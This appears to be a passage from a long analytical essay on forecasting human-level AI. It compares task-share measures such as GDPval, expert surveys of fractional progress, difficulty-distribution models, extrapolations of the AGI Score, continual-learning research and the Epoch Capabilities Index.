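Automating the first 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25. Going from 80% to 90% doubles output, because people can then put twice as much effort into each remaining task. With unlimited AI, Davidson's best guess is that the full effect could be up to the cube of this multiplier, or about 2 when 20% of tasks are automated and 8 when 50% are. He applies the same reasoning to research, so AI progress accelerates as the share of automated tasks rises.

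Davidson guesses how much compute AI would need at 20% and at 100%. He interpolates between these guesses, as his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains, rather than extending a trend in measured shares. His three-year estimate is only as reliable as those guesses. Measuring the share could test the forecast, but he acknowledges that this would be hard. In 2023 he estimated from the size of the AI market that the share AI could readily automate was below 1%. GPT-5.5's results of 85% and 6% fall on opposite sides of his 20% starting point, so these benchmarks can't show whether the three years have begun.

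### Work that the task lists miss

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a written list of tasks leaves out part of most jobs. GDPval gives a model everything it needs in one request, but a lawyer may have to talk with a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require it. In the toy economy, neither benchmark would cover the half-week the programmer spends agreeing with users on what to build.

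Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change office jobs more than eliminate them. Coding agents have already shifted programmers' time towards planning, delegating and checking, and other professions may follow. Their argument is a good objection to reading GDPval as the share of jobs that machines can do. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's definition, because deciding what the client needs is also a cognitive task and belongs on his list, although somebody still has to devise a test for it.

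Machines can also make a task unnecessary without doing it. Davis points out that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. Online booking, for example, replaced many phone calls to travel agents, though no machine had to learn to hold those conversations. Under a strict comparison, the calls would still count as unmatched, although hardly anyone needs them. Counting a task as done when customers get the same result in another way would fix this, but the share would then no longer compare machines with people at the same activity.

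What machines can do also differs from what employers use them for. OpenAI estimates that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but this excludes the time people spend checking and correcting the work and fitting it into the workplace. Patwardhan and colleagues defend measuring capability directly because adoption lags behind, sometimes by decades, as it did with electricity. That is a fair defence if the aim is to forecast general AI, but forecasting employment also requires knowing how quickly firms change. Davidson's model omits the delay between developing AI and deploying it.

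A list of paid work also omits much of what people can do. For example, it includes cooking dinner in a restaurant but not cooking for one's family. Time-use surveys could show how many hours people spend on unpaid work, but a forecaster would still have to choose a wage for looking after one's own children. The AGI Score avoids this problem by leaving out economic value.

GDPval and Davidson leave out physical work for a different reason, since Nilsson's employment test included it. GDPval covers registered nurses, but a typical task for them is writing a care plan, so a machine could do well without being able to take a patient's blood pressure. Leaving the roofer's helper out of the toy economy raises the machines' share by value from 42% to 54%. Davidson's restriction to cognitive work makes sense for his purpose, because AI that automated all of it could greatly accelerate research,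 including research on robots. But that AI would not pass Nilsson's test until robots could do the physical jobs too.

Paid work also changes as machines improve. If coding machines halved the programmer's wage, the share in the toy economy would fall from 42% to 38%, although the machines could do as much as before. If people stopped doing the automated tasks and the forecaster dropped them from the list, the share would fall to zero. The programmer might also get a new task, such as checking the machine's code. The share might never reach 100% if forecasters kept the list up to date, because people would keep moving to tasks that machines could not yet do.

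Davidson addresses this problem by keeping the 2020 weights. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. Mazeika and colleagues borrow the idea for "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing their fixed set of projects when each is done by the cheapest successful method, human or machine. Using a fixed list makes the shares from different years comparable.

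Davidson acknowledges that the set of tasks in the economy is not literally fixed. A fixed list therefore gradually goes out of date. A list drawn up in 1900 would have given great weight to farm work, so tractors and combine harvesters would have greatly raised the share of tasks machines could do without bringing general AI any closer. Reaching 100% would still have required a machine that could teach a class and try a court case, but not one that could write software, because nobody did that for a living in 1900.

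## Asking researchers how much of the distance their field has covered

Speech recognition software can improve for twenty years and still make more mistakes than people do. The share measure would record none of that improvement. A forecaster can instead ask specialists how far their own field has come. If A is the level of the field at some starting date, B is its level now and C is the human level, then

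Fraction of the distance covered = (B − A) / (C − A)

Suppose ten fields start at the same time and each covers 5% of the distance every year. After 19 years, each has covered 95%, but the share of matched fields is still zero. A year later, the share is 100%.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed participants about the share directly, asking when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given percentage of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. To answer, participants had to consider every kind of human work, whereas the distance question only requires specialists to know their own field.

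### Hanson's informal survey

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began collecting answers to the distance question in 2012. In his blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, which he updated until 2017, he guessed that research on probability, the part of AI he knew best, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years. He then put the question to about 15 experts, mostly at conferences and workshops, about the previous twenty years in their own subfields. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever has gone well.

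If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, it needs another 20/f − 20 years. An answer of 10% therefore implies 180 more years, and an answer of 5% implies 380. The table shows the years implied by some of the answers.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years still needed | Human level reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | 2093 |
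| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | 2392 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | After 3994 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | After 5997 |

Kautz and another expert, Boi Faltings, also said that machines had reached human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.

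These dates are very sensitive to the guesses. Few people could say whether their field had covered 5% of the distance or 7%, but the higher figure shortens the wait from 380 years to 266.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI) for Hanson's data. This is exactly what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies, after subtracting the eight years to 2020. The calculation assumes that each field keeps its average speed and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, at which point only about 50% of subfields have been matched. The share would reach 100% only when the slowest field reached human level, which on Husfeldt's answer would be in about the year 6000.

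AI Impacts gives conflicting counts of how many of Hanson's experts thought progress was speeding up. The summary of its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) gives one, but the table on the same page lists four. Its 2020 page also lists four, along with three who saw steady progress, two who saw a slowdown and six who gave no answer. The later count is better. The summary was probably correct when AI Impacts published it in December 2014, since the other three reports of acceleration date from 2015 and 2016. Those three experts all placed the speed-up within the previous five years.

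### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a similar question to machine learning researchers. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then considered three points: (A) where the area was when they started, (B) where it was at the time of the survey, and (C) where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities" at the tasks the area studies. They gave the distance from A to B as a percentage of the distance from A to C. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

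For example, an answer of 15% from a researcher who had spent six years in an area implies a total of 40 years, of which 34 remained in 2016 and 30 in 2020. AI Impacts made this calculation for 107 of the 111 answers. It left out the four researchers who said their area had already covered 100% or more, which makes the median slightly later.

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
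| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| All respondents in 2016 | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Broad area, such as machine learning | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow area, such as robotics | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The last two rows contain 139 answers, 32 more than the total, and AI Impacts does not explain why. Their order is also odd, because if human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in every subfield, the broad area should take at least as long as a typical narrow one. The 12-year difference between them therefore deserves little weight.

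Some of the areas that respondents named also have no obvious human level. Speech recognition can be compared with how well people transcribe speech, but it is much less clear what human-level ability would mean in "optimization" or "manifold learning", which are families of mathematical methods.

### Why the medians differ tenfold

Experience accounts for part of the gap between 36 and 372 years. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, and he suggested that AI Impacts apply the same filter to the 2016 data. Doing so raised the median to 142 years but left only eight people.

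Veterans and newcomers can give very different answers even if they agree about everything that has happened, because they average over different periods. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 15% in the next five. Someone who was there throughout reports 20% in 20 years, which implies 80 more years. Someone who arrived five years ago started with 95% of the distance left and has seen the field cover 15 of those 95 points, or about 16%, which implies only about 27 more years.

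In 2016, 67% of the researchers surveyed said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. If the recent pace is the better guide, newcomers' answers are more useful. AI Impacts also says that newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

The results also depend on which fields and people are included. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey because it went only to machine learning researchers. His sample was also informal, and Open Philanthropy objected that he had not selected his respondents by any objective criterion. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) that his conversational method might have encouraged people to agree with him, since their answers were close to his own.

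Grace wrote that post to explain why surveys that asked researchers for a date put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away, while Hanson's answers implied centuries. The larger survey seemed to resolve this discrepancy. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years. That is 36 years from 2020, the same as the extrapolated figure. But the match depends on the wording, because researchers who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a median of 90 years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives such surveys little weight, partly because wording had similar effects in 2023 and partly because most experts seem not to have thought much about forecasting AGI.

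Hanson regards these inconsistencies as a reason to prefer his question. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people asked about AI in general rely on simple theories and neglect the messy details. He compared this to how people expect a happy marriage but are unsure how next week will go with their partner. A researcher who has spent 20 years on a set of problems knows which obstacles remain. He also expected AI to advance through many small innovations, which would keep the arrival date fairly close to the average estimate. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and possibly several.

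Hanson's argument is a good reason to trust specialists on what their field cannot yet do. To turn that knowledge into a date, they must also judge how large the remaining obstacles are compared with the ones already overcome, and 20 years of experience may not help much with that. Hanson added that past experience is relevant only if the field continues with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

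### The computing power that a straight line assumes

The 372-year forecast is open to a reductio ad absurdum based on the growth of computing power. The computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold over the two decades that Hanson's first respondents described. If the next 372 years resemble those two decades, computing power must keep growing too.

If the price of computation keeps falling by a factor of ten every 7.7 years, its historical rate, the same money would buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much computation after 372 years. If the world economy also grows by 3.5% a year, and spending on the largest training run grows with it, that spending would be more than 100,000 times as large. Together, these would increase the computation used in the largest run by a factor of more than 10⁵³. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, so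 the largest training run in 2392 would use more than 10⁷⁶.

This is far more computation than evolution used to produce the human brain. It would be very surprising if engineers, who can copy what works and discard the rest, needed so much more. The 142-year forecast from the veterans of 2016 is more plausible, but it still implies a training run of about 10⁴³ operations.

Physical limits would stop computing power long before it grew by a factor of 10⁵³. That doesn't make the forecast more plausible, because the absurd part is how much computation human-level AI would supposedly need. A better reply to the reductio is that computing power may not be the main limit on AI progress. Even with unlimited computers, researchers might not know how to build a general AI, and finding out could take centuries. The reductio doesn't refute someone who believes this, but it does rule out combining the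 372-year forecast with the view that AI progress comes mainly from more computing power.

The experts' answers could be right and the forecast still wrong if the fraction grows slowly at first and quickly near the end. For example, a field whose performance doubles every four years and must rise 1,024-fold to reach the human level needs ten doublings, or 40 years. After 20 years, its performance has risen 32-fold, so it has covered 31/1,023 of the distance, or about 3%. Extending that progress in a straight line gives another 640 years, but the field needs only 20 more.

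An expert in this field might also report no acceleration, because each doubling took as long as the last. Grace had suggested that experts may measure distance on one scale and judge acceleration on another, which could explain Hanson's answers.

Evolution is a rough analogy. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the history of life on Earth had passed, yet most researchers would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. If so, most of the perceived distance is covered in the last small part of the process. A low estimate of the distance covered so far is therefore weak evidence that human-level AI is a long way off. But the analogy does not give a new date, because the experts did not say which scale they had in mind.

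The 2016 median of 36 years also depends on computing power. In the years before the survey, the computation used to train the largest models grew about tenfold a year. No company could pay for 36 more years of that growth, so maintaining the same speed of progress would require another source of growth.

### How the estimates have fared

Language is the easiest of Hanson's fields to check. Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's implies 2196. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025, 68 years before the earlier date. Peter Norvig, another of Hanson's experts, said in 2014 that machines still had far to go at answering deeper questions. Romero and colleagues now report that leading models outscore experts on graduate-level science questions.

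The OECD's language scale sets a stricter standard, which the best models of 2025 did not meet. But even if machines took another 20 years to satisfy the strictest judges, Cardie's date, the most optimistic in the table, would be nearly half a century too late.

Analogical reasoning also seems to have advanced quickly. In late 2024, the o3 preview beat the average person's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which test something close to it. A straight-line projection from Mitchell's answer had machines reaching human level in 2392. One kind of puzzle doesn't cover the whole field, but on that projection machines would have covered about 8% of the distance by late 2024.

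Progress in robotic grasping is harder to judge, because the AGI Score, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all leave it out. The straight-line projection could greatly underestimate progress in language and still be roughly right for grasping.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also forecast when AI would reach particular milestones, such as beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found no consistent bias, since they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so the researchers did only a little better, even though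 these were short-range questions with clear outcomes.

Asking the distance question repeatedly would test whether progress is steady without waiting for any field to reach human level. Suppose a researcher with ten years in a field answered 20% in 2016, which implies human level in 2056. If progress is steady, the same researcher should answer 32% in 2022, and the implied date stays at 2056. An answer of 50% would move the date to 2038. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question with the same three points, so forecasters can compare the two sets of answers if they allow for differences in experience. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents to the 2023 survey again said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their field. Half of them had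 worked in it for five years or less.

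## How the share could grow over time

How quickly the share grows depends on how fast AI improves and how the difficulties of the listed abilities are distributed. In a simple model, each ability has a difficulty, and AI's general capability rises by one unit a year. AI matches an ability when its capability passes that ability's difficulty, so the share is the fraction of abilities whose difficulty AI has passed.

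Suppose the difficulties follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread. If capability starts at zero, then after t years

Share = Φ((t − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The table uses a mean of 10 and two different spreads.

| Year | Share with a standard deviation of 2 | Share with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
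|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 16% | 0% |
| 9 | 31% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 69% | 98% |
| 12 | 84% | 100% |
| 14 | 98% | 100% |

At the same rate of capability growth, the share takes eight years to go from 2% to 98% with a standard deviation of 2, and two years with a standard deviation of 0.5. In year 8 of the narrow case, a forecaster would count no matched abilities, three years before AI had matched nearly all of them.

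Straight-line forecasts are inaccurate even in the wide case. A line through the counts from years 6 and 8 reaches 100% in year 20, about six years after the actual share has reached 98%. A line through the counts from years 8 and 10 reaches 100% just before year 13, when the actual share is 93%.

The last few percentage points depend on the hardest abilities, and a longer list tends to include harder ones. If a forecaster draws 10 abilities at random from the wide curve, AI matches the hardest in about year 13 on average, compared with year 15 for 100 abilities and the middle of year 16 for 1,000. A longer list therefore delays the date of 100% even if AI is equally capable.

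The model assumes that capability is a single number that rises steadily. The jagged profile is evidence against a single number. Steady growth has more support, at least recently. In Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. But Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.3 points higher, so nearly all of the rise came in the last two and a quarter years of that period.

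The spread is a bigger problem, because until AI matches an ability, a forecaster knows only that its difficulty is above AI's current level. In year 10 of the model, half of the list remains, and the count alone can't show whether the rest will take one more year or thirty. The bell curve gives an answer only because it is symmetrical, which means assuming that the difficulties of the remaining half mirror those of the matched half.

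### What could bunch the difficulties together

Moravec's paradox offers one way to guess which abilities will be hard for machines to match. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that the older skills are harder to reproduce because evolution has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than abstract thought.

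Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's evolutionary age alone is not enough to predict how hard it will be for AI. Communication is old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. A skill should be hard for AI if it is old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce, as with sight and muscle control.

Erdil supports this by comparing how much information the genome and the brain can hold. By his count, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 100 terabytes, so the genome can't store what a brain knows. Evolution must instead have shaped the brain's layout and learning rules, and for the oldest skills those rules are still better than anything engineers have found. This would explain why current systems can use more data and computation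 than a brain and still do worse at some things.

Erdil also proposes a rough way to estimate how hard it will be for machines to match an ability they lack. People differ little in skills that evolution has optimized heavily. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. So the wider the gap between the median person and the best people with equal training, the sooner AI should match the ability. On this basis, he expected early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, novels, music and digital art, and much of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

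The AGI Score broadly fits Erdil's account. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for visual reasoning. It also scored zero for long-term memory storage, which Erdil doesn't discuss but which fits his account because animals could remember where to find food long before humans did algebra.

If Moravec was right, the difficulties may form two clusters instead of one bell curve. Suppose half of the abilities have difficulties averaging 6 and the other half averaging 14, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. The share would be 49% in year 8 and 51% in year 12. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect the share to take another 86 years to reach 100%, but it would reach 99% in year 16.

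In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. He points out that nobody has tested it, and suspects that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the remaining tasks make it look as though what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

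This objection is weaker against the share measure than against the paradox in general, because a list of human abilities leaves out tasks that neither people nor machines can do. But the list should include tasks that are easy for both, and omitting them because they seem too dull to mention would make the share too low.

Narayanan's best counterexample is object recognition. It was a standard example of a hard problem for AI until about 2012, when performance rose sharply because researchers had begun to train neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas behind this dated from the 1980s. Anyone who had rated object recognition as very difficult because of its evolutionary age would have been badly wrong. Narayanan suggests that the supply of feedback may matter more than evolutionary age. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won,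 but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. If so, "reasoning" has no single difficulty, because it would be easy in chess and hard in law.

If AI follows Karnofsky's progression from insects through mice and monkeys to humans, all distinctively human abilities are about equally difficult, which the difficulty model represents as a very small standard deviation. The published AGI Scores rule out the extreme version of this view, because GPT-5 matched educated adults at reading and writing but lacked a kind of memory that mice have. A weaker version could still hold for the abilities that machines have not yet matched.

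Abilities can also arrive together because they depend on the same missing part. If an ability needs several parts, AI matches it only when the last part is in place, so its difficulty is that of its hardest part:

Difficulty of an ability = max(difficulties of the parts it needs)

Suppose 60 of the 100 abilities on a list require long-term memory, which has a difficulty of 15, and no other part has a difficulty above 12. The share reaches 40% by year 12 and stays there until year 15, when it jumps to 100%. The other parts could have any difficulties up to 12 without changing this.

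Long tasks produce a milder version of the same effect. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. If a task counts as matched when the system succeeds in half of its attempts, a modest improvement across all tasks could push many of them over the threshold at about the same time.

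### Trends and first principles

Counting matched abilities can't distinguish between these possibilities, so some forecasters start from the nature of the tasks instead. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending past progress works better for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very badly, he thinks it is better to reason from first principles, using factors such as how much computation a human brain uses and how much training data is available.

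His evidence is a series of forecasts by people who expected future AI to resemble the AI of their day. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, which suited the systems of the time. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do has no entry for question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities that stood out by 2025.

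Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. Of that work, 23% would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Erdil accepts the result as an estimate for better language models. He objects that the calculation keeps the 20% fixed for a decade, when most of the gains should come from tasks that AI can't yet do.

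For those tasks he uses the brain as proof that a solution exists. A human reaches the age of 30 on about 10²⁴ operations of computation, which AI developers passed in about 2023. He concludes that what they lack is the brain's learning algorithm. Evolution found that algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. That leaves 15 factors of ten. If the discovery is equally likely to come at each factor, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is

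3 / 15 = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the whole approach is mistaken, then argues that the true figure should be considerably higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Very little in this estimate comes from data. Nothing shows that each factor of ten is equally likely. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the low end of his range for past computation, would reduce the 20% to 16%. His history is also one-sided, since it lists failed trend forecasts but no failed first-principles forecasts. Bio Anchors also based its forecast on the brain, and its headline date now looks decades too late.

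His advice about when to use each method is still sound. He predicted that early systems would score so badly on a benchmark of remote work that a straight-line projection would put success decades or centuries away. The Remote Labor Index appeared later that year with a top score of 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score had risen more than sixfold, probably in part because of better software around the models.

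### Extending the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%. The releases were about 2.4 years apart, so a straight line through the two scores rises by 12.5 points a year. At that rate, gaining the 38 more points needed to reach 95% would take about three years, until August 2028.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens out as it nears 100%. On such a curve, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year:

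ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, and a and b are constants. The left-hand side is −0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.28 for GPT-5, an increase of 0.53 a year. At that rate, it would reach 2.94, which corresponds to a score of 95%, five years after GPT-5, in August 2030.

The difficulty model gives a third date. Its bell curve of difficulties fits both scores if the midpoint is in early 2025 and the standard deviation is about three years. An exponential curve, on which the score grows by the same percentage every year, gives a fourth date.

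| Curve through 27% and 57% | Date of 95% |
|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2027 |
| Straight line | August 2028 |
| Bell curve of difficulties | January 2030 |
| Logistic | August 2030 |

All four curves pass exactly through both points, so the scores give no reason to prefer any one of them. The scores are also uncertain. If another grader gave GPT-5 60% instead of 57%, the straight line would reach 95% in February 2028, and if the grader gave it 54%, the line would reach 95% in March 2029.

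Breaking the total down by domain shows a worse problem. The next table extends a separate straight line for each domain where GPT-5 lost points.

| Domain | Points GPT-5 missed | Points gained since GPT-4 | Straight line reaches full marks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | 7 | 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 4 | 6 | 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | 2027 |
| Visual processing | 6 | 4 | 2029 |
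| Working memory | 6 | 2 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | 0 | No date |
| Speed | 7 | 0 | No date |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | No date |

Of the 43 missing points, 23 are in domains that gained nothing between the two models. If those domains stayed where they were, the total could never exceed 77%. A third of the past gains came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks and cannot gain more. Extending the total in a straight line therefore means assuming that progress in other domains will speed up by exactly enough to replace those gains.

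### Khoja's forecast by domain

Adam Khoja forecasts a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Those dates fall a few months after the straight line and the logistic curve reach 95%. The agreement doesn't confirm the curves, because he arrived at his dates differently. Khoja and Hiscott go through the domains and ask whether closing each gap requires ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a change on the scale of the language-model architecture.

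This approach can use progress that scores in whole points miss. The speed score didn't change, but they report that models have become dramatically faster and cheaper each year at any given level of performance. In visual working memory, GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests how well a model remembers a space while moving through it, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was still below the human average, but the increase gives forecasters a trend to extend.

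Some of Khoja and Hiscott's judgments are less well supported. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a system can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expect ordinary engineering to bring large improvements, arguing that general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. They acknowledge that Yann LeCun and other researchers think this ability may need a more fundamental advance. By Erdil's rule, trends are a poor guide to progress on this ability.

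The forecast depends heavily on long-term memory storage, the one domain that they think needs a breakthrough. A score above 95% requires more than half of the marks for storage, so Khoja's 50% implies at least a 50% chance that a public model will earn those marks by the end of 2028. If the other nine domains had an 80% chance of being good enough by then, independently of storage, the chance for storage would have to be about 63% to give 50% overall.

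### Continual learning in 2026

The storage domain measures continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what one already knows. Neural networks learn by changing their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that developers can't just leave this process running because training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before. Researchers first found this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and have seen it ever since. Human brains seem to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

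Experts disagreed sharply about how soon AI systems would be able to keep learning after deployment. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected no solution within the next few years, and according to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him that the problem was a major bottleneck. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described AI systems as unable to learn after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has unusual expertise, but also a reason to be optimistic, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

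Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, or adding new parts to the network for new skills. Google's Nested Learning method makes different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that some follow the immediate context and others keep stable patterns. Google reports that Hope, a prototype built this way, beat a standard model on language and common-sense tests and did well at finding details in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that these results don't resolve the problem of forgetting. He also sees a commercial obstacle, since customers trust a model partly because it works consistently from day to day, and a model that kept learning might not.

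Developers have made clearer progress with memory outside the model. A program stores notes from past conversations and passes the relevant ones to the model, whose weights stay the same. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) tested such a program on LongMemEval, which asks about facts from earlier chat sessions. Using a model small enough to run on one high-end consumer graphics card, the program matched or beat two memory systems that used the much stronger GPT-4o and scored 71.2% and 81.6%. On this test, good note-keeping seems to matter more than a powerful model.

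But remembering facts is only part of learning. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, every answer in LongMemEval is something a person literally said in the conversation, so the test can't show whether a system has picked up how that person thinks. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that systems good at making recommendations from memory often failed when they had to reason about what they remembered. Every system's scores also fell sharply once the evaluation accounted for forgetting.

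External memory can improve a system's performance as well as its recall. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave AI agents a complete, searchable log of what they had done in the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.7 to 21 percentage points higher with the log than without it. A fuller log helped much more than one that kept only the last 25 actions. But the record of a game is much shorter than the weeks of accumulated context that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

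Newer benchmarks come closer to testing learning on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests whether experience helps with later tasks in areas such as software engineering, database queries and forecasting epidemics. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles. What an agent learns in one assignment can help with the others in the series. The exam's definition of continual learning includes both changes to a model's weights and information that a system saves outside them.

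That definition matters for the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and they don't regard database lookups as a substitute. Under that standard, none of these memory programs is clearly the breakthrough that Khoja's forecast depends on. But a chatbot with good notes could answer the sample questions Hendrycks and colleagues give for the domain, such as what was on a shopping list or how yesterday's draft of a novel ended.

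If a grader accepted external memory and gave GPT-5 six of the 10 points for storage, its total would rise to 63%. A straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals would then reach 95% in September 2027 instead of August 2028. If GPT-4 had the same memory program and also received six points, the line would reach 95% in February 2028.

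## Scales proposed because they can be extrapolated

A percentage is awkward to extrapolate because it cannot go above 100%, and when a benchmark saturates, its harder replacement starts a new series. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 post that introduced time horizons, adds that most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. Some include impossible questions, so no model can reach 100%. In others, the questions cluster at similar difficulties, so scores stall while models are between clusters and jump when they reach the next one.

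Forecasters have therefore looked for scales with no upper limit. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability C is above or below the benchmark's difficulty D:

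Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. ADeLe uses a similar curve, but its developers rate each question's difficulty in advance, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' results.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and another has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
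|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

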